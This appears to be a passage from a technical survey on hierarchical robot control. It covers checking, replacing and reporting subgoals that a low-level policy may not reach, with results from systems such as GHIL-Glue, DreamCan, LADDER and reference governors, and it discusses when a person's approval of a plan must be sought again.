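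Unlike SayCan, Text2Motion can stop without executing a plan. It first prompts the language model for five complete plans and keeps those that are predicted to reach the goal and pass the variance test. If none remains, it tries to build a plan one skill at a time, and if that also fails, it reports a planning failure and the robot doesn't move. However, the algorithm sets no minimum success probability, so the robot would execute a plan with a 5% chance of success if it were the only one left and the networks all gave that estimate.

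The test can fail in other ways. Eight networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, as the distance networks with shared layers did. The calibration used only nonsensical commands, so a sensible command involving an unusual object, or a predicted state slightly outside the data, might produce a variance below the threshold. The test also rejects unfamiliar skills that would have worked.

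Agia's (2026) dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, includes both systems and adds monitors that check the worker for inconsistent behaviour and lack of progress as it acts. These monitors can catch some failures that a check made in advance would miss.

### Filtering generated images

Some planners produce a picture of the next subgoal instead of choosing from a list. SuSIE edits the current camera image to show the scene about 20 steps later, and its low-level policy tries to make the scene match the edited image. UniPi generates a short video, and its low-level policy infers the actions that lead from each frame to the next. Both planners started as image or video models trained on internet data, so they can draw scenes with objects that the robot has never handled.

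Subgoal images go wrong in two ways. Some are off-task, such as a gripper reaching for a drawer handle when the instruction is to put sushi in a bowl. Others show the right step but contain artefacts, such as a block with the wrong shape or a bowl that isn't in the scene. *GHIL-Glue* (Hatch, Balakrishna et al., 2024) addresses each problem separately.

For off-task pictures, they train a classifier, f(s, g, l), to estimate the probability that moving from the current image s to the subgoal image g makes progress on the instruction l. The positive examples come from successful recordings, with g taken 16 to 24 steps after s. There are equally many negative examples, of three kinds:

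| Negative example | How the program makes it | Share of negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong instruction | Keep both images and substitute an instruction from elsewhere | 40% |
| Reverse direction | Swap the current image and the subgoal | 40% |
| Wrong goal image | Keep the current image and the instruction, and substitute a subgoal from elsewhere | 20% |

The first kind forces the classifier to use the instruction. The reversed pairs teach it which way the task should progress. If the sushi is already in the gripper, an image of it back on the table still looks realistic, even though it would be a step backwards. None of the three kinds requires failure labels or recorded robot actions.

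At run time, the planner generates four to eight candidates, and the worker receives the one with the highest score. If each candidate has an independent 30% chance of being on-task, at least one of four is on-task 76% of the time, and at least one of eight 94% of the time. Generating more candidates does not help if the planner never produces a useful image. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, notes the same limit for filters on robot actions and adds that a high score may reflect visual bias instead of real progress.

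Hatch and colleagues report that when the instruction was to put a banana in a drawer, the classifier gave its highest scores to pictures of the banana going into a bowl. They suggest this happened because the training data contained so many placements in bowls. A filter can therefore make the same kind of substitution as VLA policies, because it learned from similar recordings. In one run the robot started to follow one of these pictures but recovered when the next set of candidates all showed the drawer. Like SayCan, the filter has no minimum score, so it passes on the highest-scoring candidate even when all eight are wrong.

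To handle artefacts in generated goal images, Hatch and colleagues change how they train the low-level policy and the classifier. Robot-learning programs commonly crop training images at random and alter their brightness, contrast and colour, so that the network learns to ignore such differences. These programs usually apply the same alterations to the current image and the goal image, so the policy never trains on a goal whose colours or framing differ from those of the camera image, although generated goals often differ in this way. GHIL-Glue chooses the alterations for the two images separately.

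### Why a better picture was not enough

Hatch and colleagues tested each change alone and both together on CALVIN, in a simulated room that was not in the training data. The table shows the average number of tasks completed in a row, out of five.

| Version | SuSIE | UniPi |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.94 | 1.02 |
| Filtering only | 2.96 | 1.36 |
| Separate alterations only | 3.51 | 1.10 |
| Both | 3.69 | 1.56 |

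Filtering alone barely changed SuSIE's results because artefacts in the planner's pictures still disrupted the worker. When the classifier was trained with separate alterations but the worker was not, the average was 2.93, no better than the original system, even though the better classifier was choosing the pictures. Once the worker could cope with artefacts, the same filter raised the average from 3.51 to 3.69.

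The classifier, like the worker, needs to be robust to artefacts. With a robust worker but a classifier trained in the usual way, the average was 3.56, so most of the filter's benefit disappeared.

UniPi shows the opposite pattern, probably because its worker compares two frames of the same generated video. Both frames have similar colours and flaws, so the mismatch is smaller and choosing a better video helps straight away. An engineer who tested a filter only on SuSIE's original worker might have concluded that subgoal selection didn't matter.

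Hatch and colleagues tested each method on a real robot arm, running four tasks 30 times each with new objects and scenes. SuSIE succeeded in 65 of 120 trials, and adding both changes raised this to 84. OpenVLA, which has no planner, succeeded in 74. Nearly half of the improvement over SuSIE came from one task, putting sushi on a towel, where successes rose from 19 to 28. The real-robot trials compared only the complete method with the original, so they don't measure the effect of each change separately.

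The classifier measures progress on the task, and its training does not depend on the worker. It would give a picture of an open drawer the same score whether the worker opens drawers reliably or has never managed to grip a handle. Hatch and colleagues acknowledge this when they propose, as future work, training a value function for the worker and using it to judge whether the worker can achieve each subgoal.

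### Scoring subgoals by the worker's ability

*HERAKLES* (2025) checks subgoals for agents that use a language model as the planner. A competency estimator, trained on the low-level policy's own attempts, predicts whether the policy will complete a subgoal from the current state. The planner can choose only subgoals that the policy is predicted to complete reliably. The estimator keeps training as the policy improves, so more subgoals can become available.

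*HERAKLES* adds an exploration parameter so that the worker keeps practising subgoals it can't yet complete. Its check differs from the one Hatch and colleagues proposed because the planner picks from a defined set of subgoals and doesn't generate new ones.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dream What I Can*, bring reachability to image subgoals. Their system, DreamCan, learns how easily one image in a set of robot videos leads to another, and gives each pair the score

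R(s, g) = E[γ^τ],

where τ is the number of steps needed to reach g from s and γ is 0.95. A goal that always takes 10 steps scores 0.60, and one that is never reached scores 0. The score mixes speed with reliability. A goal that takes 10 steps half the time and is otherwise never reached scores 0.30, about the same as one that always takes 24 steps. A planner with a deadline of 15 steps would want to treat those two goals very differently.

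The score follows the shortest route, not just the time elapsed in a video. In one recording, the robot grasped a nut, dropped it and grasped it again about 100 steps later, in nearly the same position. The reachability from the first grasp to the second was 0.80, whereas a score based only on elapsed time would have been 0.004.

DreamCan uses these scores to choose a few subgoals from each training video. The choice balances three terms: reachability from one subgoal to the next, progress on the task, and even spacing in time. A video model then learns to generate similar subgoals. Gao and colleagues removed terms in turn and measured success on LIBERO's set of longer tasks.

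| Terms used to choose subgoals | Success |
|---|---|
| Spacing | 81.8% |
| Spacing and reachability | 74.2% |
| Spacing and progress | 78.0% |
| Reachability and progress | 83.8% |
| All three | 91.2% |

Adding reachability to spacing alone made the results worse, perhaps because the easiest states to reach often achieve little. Adding it to both of the other terms raised success by 13.2 points. On a real two-armed robot, with 20 trials per task, DreamCan folded a cardboard box in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for a planner trained on evenly spaced subgoals. It packed unseen combinations of objects in 65% of trials, compared with 20% for that planner.

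These scores come from the videos and still don't measure the worker's own ability. Gao and colleagues assume that the worker can do roughly what the recorded robot did. They tested this in simulation by starting the system at each chosen subgoal in a demonstration and checking whether it moved the objects to within 5 cm of their places in the next subgoal, which it nearly always did. But those subgoals were real frames, and the generated pictures that the worker receives in use may be harder to follow.

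DreamCan also uses reachability only when it prepares the training data. When the planner generates several plans at run time, it ranks them by progress on the task, as GHIL-Glue does. No reachability test would reject a subgoal image that the worker can't reach.

*FEIJOA* (2026) checks at run time, but only whether the robot has a place to stand from which the next skill would be feasible. A language model directs a Spot robot, a four-legged machine with an arm, by calling navigation and manipulation tools. Before the robot walks anywhere, the navigation tool searches for such a place and rejects the call if it finds none. One test had two identical cabinets, one blocked by a chair, and another had three teddy bears, only one within reach. After each rejection, the language model tried another target, and every trial ended with the robot in a feasible position.

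A skill can fail even from a feasible position. In wider tests of the whole system, the robot completed 13 of 16 tasks that needed one or two skills and 12 of 18 that needed three to five.

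## What to do with a rejected or missed subgoal

A check can reject a subgoal before the robot moves, and a worker can miss a subgoal that passed every check. In either case, the system can replace the subgoal with one the worker can reach, request a different one from the planner, stop the robot, or let the worker try while a program monitors for signs of failure. The choice depends mainly on whether a nearby substitute would be useful and how serious a failed attempt would be.

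### Replacing a command by a stated rule

The reference governor is a standard tool in control engineering for replacing a goal. A reference is the value a controller tries to reach, such as a speed or temperature, so it corresponds to a goal. *Reference and Command Governors for Systems with Constraints* (Garone, Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky, 2016) describes governors as add-ons for systems that a controller already keeps stable. The governor receives each command before the controller does and changes it only when following it would break a limit.

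The simplest kind computes

v_t = v_{t−1} + κ(r − v_{t−1}),

where r is the requested value, v_{t−1} is the command now in force, v_t is the new command and κ lies between 0 and 1. With κ = 1 the request passes unchanged, and with κ = 0 the old command stays in force. At each step the governor picks the largest κ for which a model predicts that the system will stay within its limits.

Suppose a robot is commanded to walk at 1.0 m/s, the planner requests 3.0 m/s and the limit is 1.6 m/s. If the robot's speed follows the command without overshooting, κ is 0.3, because 1.0 + 0.3 × 2.0 = 1.6. If the robot overshoots every change by 20%, κ falls to 0.25. The new command is 1.5 m/s, and the speed peaks at 1.6 m/s.

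*Modeling and Constraint-Aware Control of Pressure Dynamics in Water Electrolysis Systems* (2025) gives the formal guarantee that the system would never break its limits if the new command stayed constant from then on. Setting κ = 0, which keeps the previous command, is also a safe fallback because that command passed the same test.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model, which in this case is linear. *Robust Data-Driven Output-Feedback Reference Governor with Quantified Model Uncertainty* (2026) builds its model from recorded data and allows for errors in it, but still requires a system that is already stable. A governor with a single κ can also be too cautious, as *Decoupled Reference Governors* (2020) points out. If a planner commands a robot to walk faster and turn faster, and only the turn is too fast, the governor limits both.

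Model predictive control (MPC) can do the governor's job and the controller's together. An MPC controller uses a model to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. If someone requests an unreachable target, an ordinary version may find that its planning problem has no solution. Krupa, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Model predictive control for tracking using artificial references*, explain a version that avoids this by choosing a substitute target, y_a, along with the actions. It minimises

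(cost of moving towards y_a) + V_o(y_a − y_r),

where y_r is the requested target and V_o penalises the distance between the two. The substitute must be a state within the limits where the system can remain. Because the request affects only the cost and not the constraints, no request can make the problem unsolvable.

Krupa and colleagues guarantee that if the problem has a solution at the start, it has one at every later step, whatever the planner requests. They also guarantee that the system converges to the requested target if it is reachable, and otherwise to the reachable target with the lowest V_o. In the earlier corridor with a wall at 4 m, a robot sent to 6 m would stop just short of the wall.

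These results require a linear model that predicts the motion exactly and limits that form a convex region, so they don't apply to a maze with corners. *Robust tracking MPC for perturbed nonlinear systems* (2025) extends the approach to nonlinear systems with disturbances. Neither guarantee limits how long convergence takes, so the system may not arrive within the planner's k steps.

The nearest target may be useless for the task, because V_o measures only distance. If a robot has to put a cup on a shelf slightly beyond its reach, the nearest reachable point may be in the air in front of the shelf. Stopping there does no harm, but if the next subgoal is to open the gripper, the cup falls. Replacement works best for quantities such as speed, where meeting part of the request gives part of the benefit, and has no obvious meaning for a subgoal such as "grasp the screw".

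Whether a governor replaces the subgoal or a learned policy silently substitutes its own, the robot pursues a goal that the planner did not command. An engineer can test the governor's rule in advance, and the governor can report the gap between r and v because its program has both. In the example, the gap is 1.4 m/s. A learned policy that makes its own compromise supplies no such number. The humanoid policy in *Loco-Loco-RL* (2026) tended to respond more weakly than commanded and sometimes ignored the commanded speed near a ledge. That may have kept the robot upright, but a planner could discover it only by measuring the robot's movement.

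### Replacement on walking robots

Exact models of walking on rough ground are hard to obtain, so some recent systems learn the robot's limits from experience. *STATE-NAV* (Yoon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained a network on eight hours of simulated walking by Digit, a two-legged robot, to predict how unstable the robot will be on a patch of ground at a given speed. The program starts at 0.5 m/s and lowers the speed in steps of 0.05 m/s until the network predicts a 97% chance that instability will stay below a set threshold.

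The route planner receives the result as a travel time, so the worker's limits affect the choice of route before the robot sets off. A metre of ground takes 2 seconds at 0.5 m/s and 10 seconds at 0.1 m/s. If the prediction is too high even at zero speed, the program assigns 0.001 m/s, so that metre appears to take 1,000 seconds and the planner searches for a route around it.

Yoon and colleagues compared this method with three other ways of judging the ground, in ten simulated trials per terrain. For the first two terrains, the table gives the better of two settings for each alternative.

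| Terrain | Speed limit from predicted instability | Same network, used as a route cost | Hand-written slope rules | Foothold scores for four-legged robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough | 100% | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| Ramp | 100% | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| Undulating | 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Challenging | 80% | 60% | 30% | 20% |

A 10-point gap represents a single trial, so only the larger differences mean much. The alternatives also slowed the robot in proportion to their own scores. Planners with no speed limit consistently failed on the undulating terrain.

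Cheng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *CMP*, rescale more complicated commands. Their worker controls a four-legged robot with an arm, and each command is a short path for the gripper. One network encodes the path as a vector z, and another turns z into joint movements. Training arranges the vectors so that commands more likely to end in a fall or another unsafe state lie farther from the centre. At run time the program computes

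z_safe = z · min(1, R / ‖z‖),

where R is the largest length allowed. With R = 2, a vector of length 5 shrinks to 40% of its length, while one of length 1.5 passes unchanged.

The worker trained mostly on targets in front of the robot. In simulation, Cheng and colleagues also gave it targets behind the robot and compared it with UMI-on-Legs, an earlier worker without this correction. They left out position errors where fewer than 30% of runs survived.

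| Worker | Survival, familiar targets | Position error, familiar targets | Survival, targets behind | Position error, targets behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMI-on-Legs | 85.3% | 4.9 cm | 4.7% | – |
| CMP, R = 100 | 94.9% | 3.5 cm | 5.1% | – |
| CMP, R = 2 | 94.7% | 4.5 cm | 46.9% | 79.0 cm |
| CMP, R = 1 | 84.2% | 15.6 cm | 82.5% | 102.2 cm |

A limit of 100 is so loose that it hardly changes any command, so nearly all of the improvement in survival on targets behind the robot comes from the rescaling. But with R = 2, the gripper was still 79 cm from its target on average.

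The real robot did better on moderately unfamiliar commands. With CMP, it survived 14 of 15 trials with an average error of 9.6 cm, while with UMI-on-Legs it survived none. In all, CMP failed in 3 of 45 hardware trials, and in two of those the rescaled command was still unsafe.

This replacement follows a stated rule, but it changes one abstract vector into another. If the program reported that it shrank a command to 40%, the planner couldn't determine from that where the gripper is now heading. Reporting the gripper's measured position would be more useful.

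A safe replacement subgoal protects the robot only if the low-level controller follows it. *Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction* (2026) tested a filter on commands sent to a simulated Digit robot. The filter cut a measure of safety violations from 1.0 to 0.23. Some violations remained because the controller did not follow the filtered commands exactly. When the policy issuing the commands had also trained with a safety reward, the filter left no violations.

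Filtering can also create unfamiliar situations. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) shows that filtering a humanoid policy's actions changes which states the robot passes through, so the policy no longer encounters the states it trained on. Fine-tuning designed around the filter reduced the time spent in violation by 91% for one policy and 21% for another, compared with training that used the filter alone.

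### Stopping and asking for another subgoal

If no substitute is useful, the system can stop the robot and ask the planner for a different subgoal. Stopping a legged robot takes care because an abrupt emergency stop can make the robot unstable, as Cheng and colleagues note.

*SafeFlow* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses standing as the safe state for a Unitree G1 humanoid. A planner turns a text command into a motion, and a worker tracks that motion. The system checks for unfamiliar wording, unstable output from the motion generator, and joint movements beyond the hardware's limits. If it finds any of these, it replaces the command with "stand", moves the robot smoothly to a standing pose and waits for the next command. It did this on the real robot when the command was "double backflip".

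The check on wording rejected 91% of 100 prompts with unfamiliar verbs, 77% of 100 prompts for extreme acrobatics, and 3.7% of ordinary prompts. A stricter threshold raised these figures to 95%, 93% and 9.4%. Like other novelty tests, this check doesn't measure feasibility. Some accepted, familiar prompts produced motions that the worker tracked with an average error of 87.4 mm, while the most stable motions from the acrobatic prompts had an error of only 56.6 mm. The check on the generator is meant to catch such cases.

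"Stand" also replaces the original goal, the backflip. If the planner receives no message about the change, it may issue the next step as if the backflip were under way.

Asking the planner for another subgoal works best when the request includes the reason the last one failed. A planner that receives only the word "rejected" may propose nearly the same subgoal again, so the system also needs a limit on repeated requests. Strict Subgoal Execution avoids this problem by ending the episode after a miss, but a robot halfway through a real job usually can't start over.

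### Telling slow from impossible

When failure has only minor consequences, attempting a subgoal may be the easiest way to find out whether it is possible. Something other than the worker then has to decide when to end the attempt, since a failing worker seldom stops by itself.

The simplest rule for giving up on a subgoal is a time limit. Suppose that 80% of a planner's subgoals are possible, and that the worker reaches 60% of those within 10 steps and 90% within 20. If it hasn't reached a subgoal after 10 steps, the chance that the subgoal is possible falls only from 80% to 62%, but after 20 steps it is 29%. A limit of 10 steps abandons many subgoals that the worker would have reached, while a limit of 20 doubles the time spent on each impossible one.

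A progress test stops the worker if it hasn't moved closer to the goal by some minimum amount in the last few steps. This would quickly stop the corridor robot that keeps pushing against the wall, but it would also stop a robot that has to move away from its goal to get round an obstacle. It wouldn't stop many of the failed runs in ConflictVLA-Bench, because the gripper kept approaching the original target after the command had become invalid.

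The program can also stop the worker early when the estimated chance of reaching the subgoal in the time left falls below a threshold. The feasibility evaluator described earlier could supply this estimate at every step. The estimate can allow for detours, but it may wrongly be near zero on an unfamiliar route, or for a worker that is slow but not stuck if the evaluator was trained on a faster one.

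*LADDER* (2026), a benchmark of 145 simulated tasks with one to ten pick-and-place subgoals each, measures the effects of these decisions. In one group of systems, a vision-language model lists the subgoals and a VLA policy carries them out. The policy runs continuously and doesn't signal when it has finished a subgoal, so each system needs a rule for moving on. One version moves on after a fixed interval, and another when the gripper opens after being closed. A third also passes the camera image to a vision-language model after each attempt and retries the subgoal if the model classifies it as incomplete. For comparison, a fourth reads the true result from the simulator.

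The first two columns of numbers are shares of all subgoals, averaged over the benchmark's three parts.

| Rule for moving on | Lost by moving on too early | Never issued | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | 43.4% | 0% | 18.4% |
| Gripper opens | 32.6% | 5.7% | 21.7% |
| Image check, then retry | 3.4% | 21.8% | 25.0% |
| True result, then retry | 0% | 24.0% | 29.6% |

The fixed interval is the median time the policy takes to complete a subgoal when the true result is available. About half of completions take longer, so frequent early moves are unsurprising.

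With the image check, the system almost never left a subgoal too early, but task completion was only 3.3 points higher than with the gripper rule. The system never issued many of the subgoals it would otherwise have left too early, because it had used up its time retrying earlier ones. On the hardest part of the benchmark, it never issued 35.2% of subgoals. Even when given the true result, the system completed fewer than a third of the tasks, so the policy was the larger problem.

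Over 23,145 checks, 88.6% of the image check's "done" verdicts were correct, but it detected only 61.8% of completed subgoals. After each missed completion, the system sent the policy back to a subgoal it had already completed.

Longer time limits would probably not help much, since half of the failed episodes completed nothing after the first 28% of their time. It may be better to set a difficult subgoal aside and try the others first. On one part of the benchmark, the version with the true result did this after 600 steps, unless the task required a fixed order. Even so, 12.3% of subgoals there remained unfinished because the system never returned to them.

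The 600-step limit was chosen for π0.5, but another policy, Cosmos-3, needs more steps per subgoal. With π0.5, the version with the true result completed 34.4% of tasks, compared with 29.0% for VoLo, a system that relies on image checks and replans. With Cosmos-3 the order reversed, with VoLo completing 25.6% and the other version 22.2%. The limit may have interrupted attempts that Cosmos-3 would have finished, although these gaps are about as large as the margins of error and the systems differ in other ways. Designers should base time limits on the speed of the low-level policy in use.

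### What to report to the planner

A useful report contains the goal commanded, the goal pursued, the state reached and the reason for stopping. The table gives three reports on a command to move to 6 m along the corridor. The wall at 4 m is present only in the first two cases.

| | Replaced | Stuck | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal commanded** | 6 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| **Goal pursued** | 3.9 m | 6 m | 6 m |
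| **State reached** | 3.9 m | 4 m | 4.5 m |
| **Reason for stopping** | Reached the replacement goal; wall ahead | No progress for 10 steps | Limit of 9 steps |
| **Sensible next step** | Find another route | Look for an obstacle | Allow more time |

A report of "failed" would not distinguish between these cases. In the first case, "succeeded" would be true only of a goal that the planner never set.

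The program should record the goal as it stands after the last component that can change it. In the humanoid system in *Model-Based Geometry-Aware Generative Optimization for Constrained Locomotion Planning* (2026), one program adjusts the velocity command, and the walking policy then clips the adjusted command. A report from the first program could therefore give a speed the robot never tried to reach.

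When a vision-language-action (VLA) policy does a different task from the one it was given without signaling the change, it can't report what it did. Reporting the commanded goal as the outcome would be false, so a separate check has to identify which object the robot picked up and where it went.

LADDER includes a system, PSP-Agent, whose tools return reports of this kind, giving whether the call succeeded and, if not, a short cause, such as the gripper closing on nothing. After two failed calls that move the arm for a subgoal, the system leaves that subgoal for later. Once it has tried every subgoal, it plans again from a new image and the reports. PSP-Agent completed 40.1% of tasks, but it used programmed movements and exact depth measurements instead of a VLA policy, so the reports may not explain the improvement.

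PSP-Agent also wrongly marked 16.2% of subgoals as complete, so a planner needs a way to settle conflicts between a report and the camera image. The system's instructions tell the planner to trust the report when the object has gone into a container the camera can't see into. On an open surface such as a plate, it should trust the image, because an object can roll away after the gripper releases it.

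### When a person has approved the plan

A person who approves a plan agrees to particular actions on particular objects in particular places. Replacing a subgoal can change any of these while the rest of the plan looks the same. Suppose someone approves a plan to put medicine in a locked cabinet, but the cabinet is beyond the robot's reach and the system chooses an open shelf 30 cm away. A child may now be able to reach the medicine. The size of the gap r − v therefore doesn't determine whether the approval still holds.

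The person's approval can include a tolerance, such as any speed below 1 m/s or any position within 5 cm on the same shelf, so that they aren't constantly asked about trivial adjustments. The robot can make replacements within the tolerance and report them afterwards. It should ask for approval again if a replacement exceeds the tolerance, involves a different object, place or person, or adds a risk or an irreversible step that was not in the original plan.

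The system should compare each replacement subgoal with the approved plan, not with the latest version of the plan. Ten successive 4 cm changes would each fall within a 5 cm tolerance but could together move the target 40 cm.

When the high-level policy replaces a subgoal, it should also recheck any rule that covers the whole plan. In LADDER, a robot can complete every subgoal and still fail the task by breaking a rule about order or which objects to leave alone. If a person approved "put everything except the eggplant on the plate", a replacement subgoal that moves the eggplant breaks that agreement, even if the low-level policy can easily achieve it.

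The same tests apply when the planner chooses a new subgoal after a rejection, because the person approved only the old one. The robot also needs a safe way to wait for an answer. Standing still may be fine in an empty room but not in a doorway or with a hot pan in the gripper, so the plan the person approves should include where and how the robot will wait.
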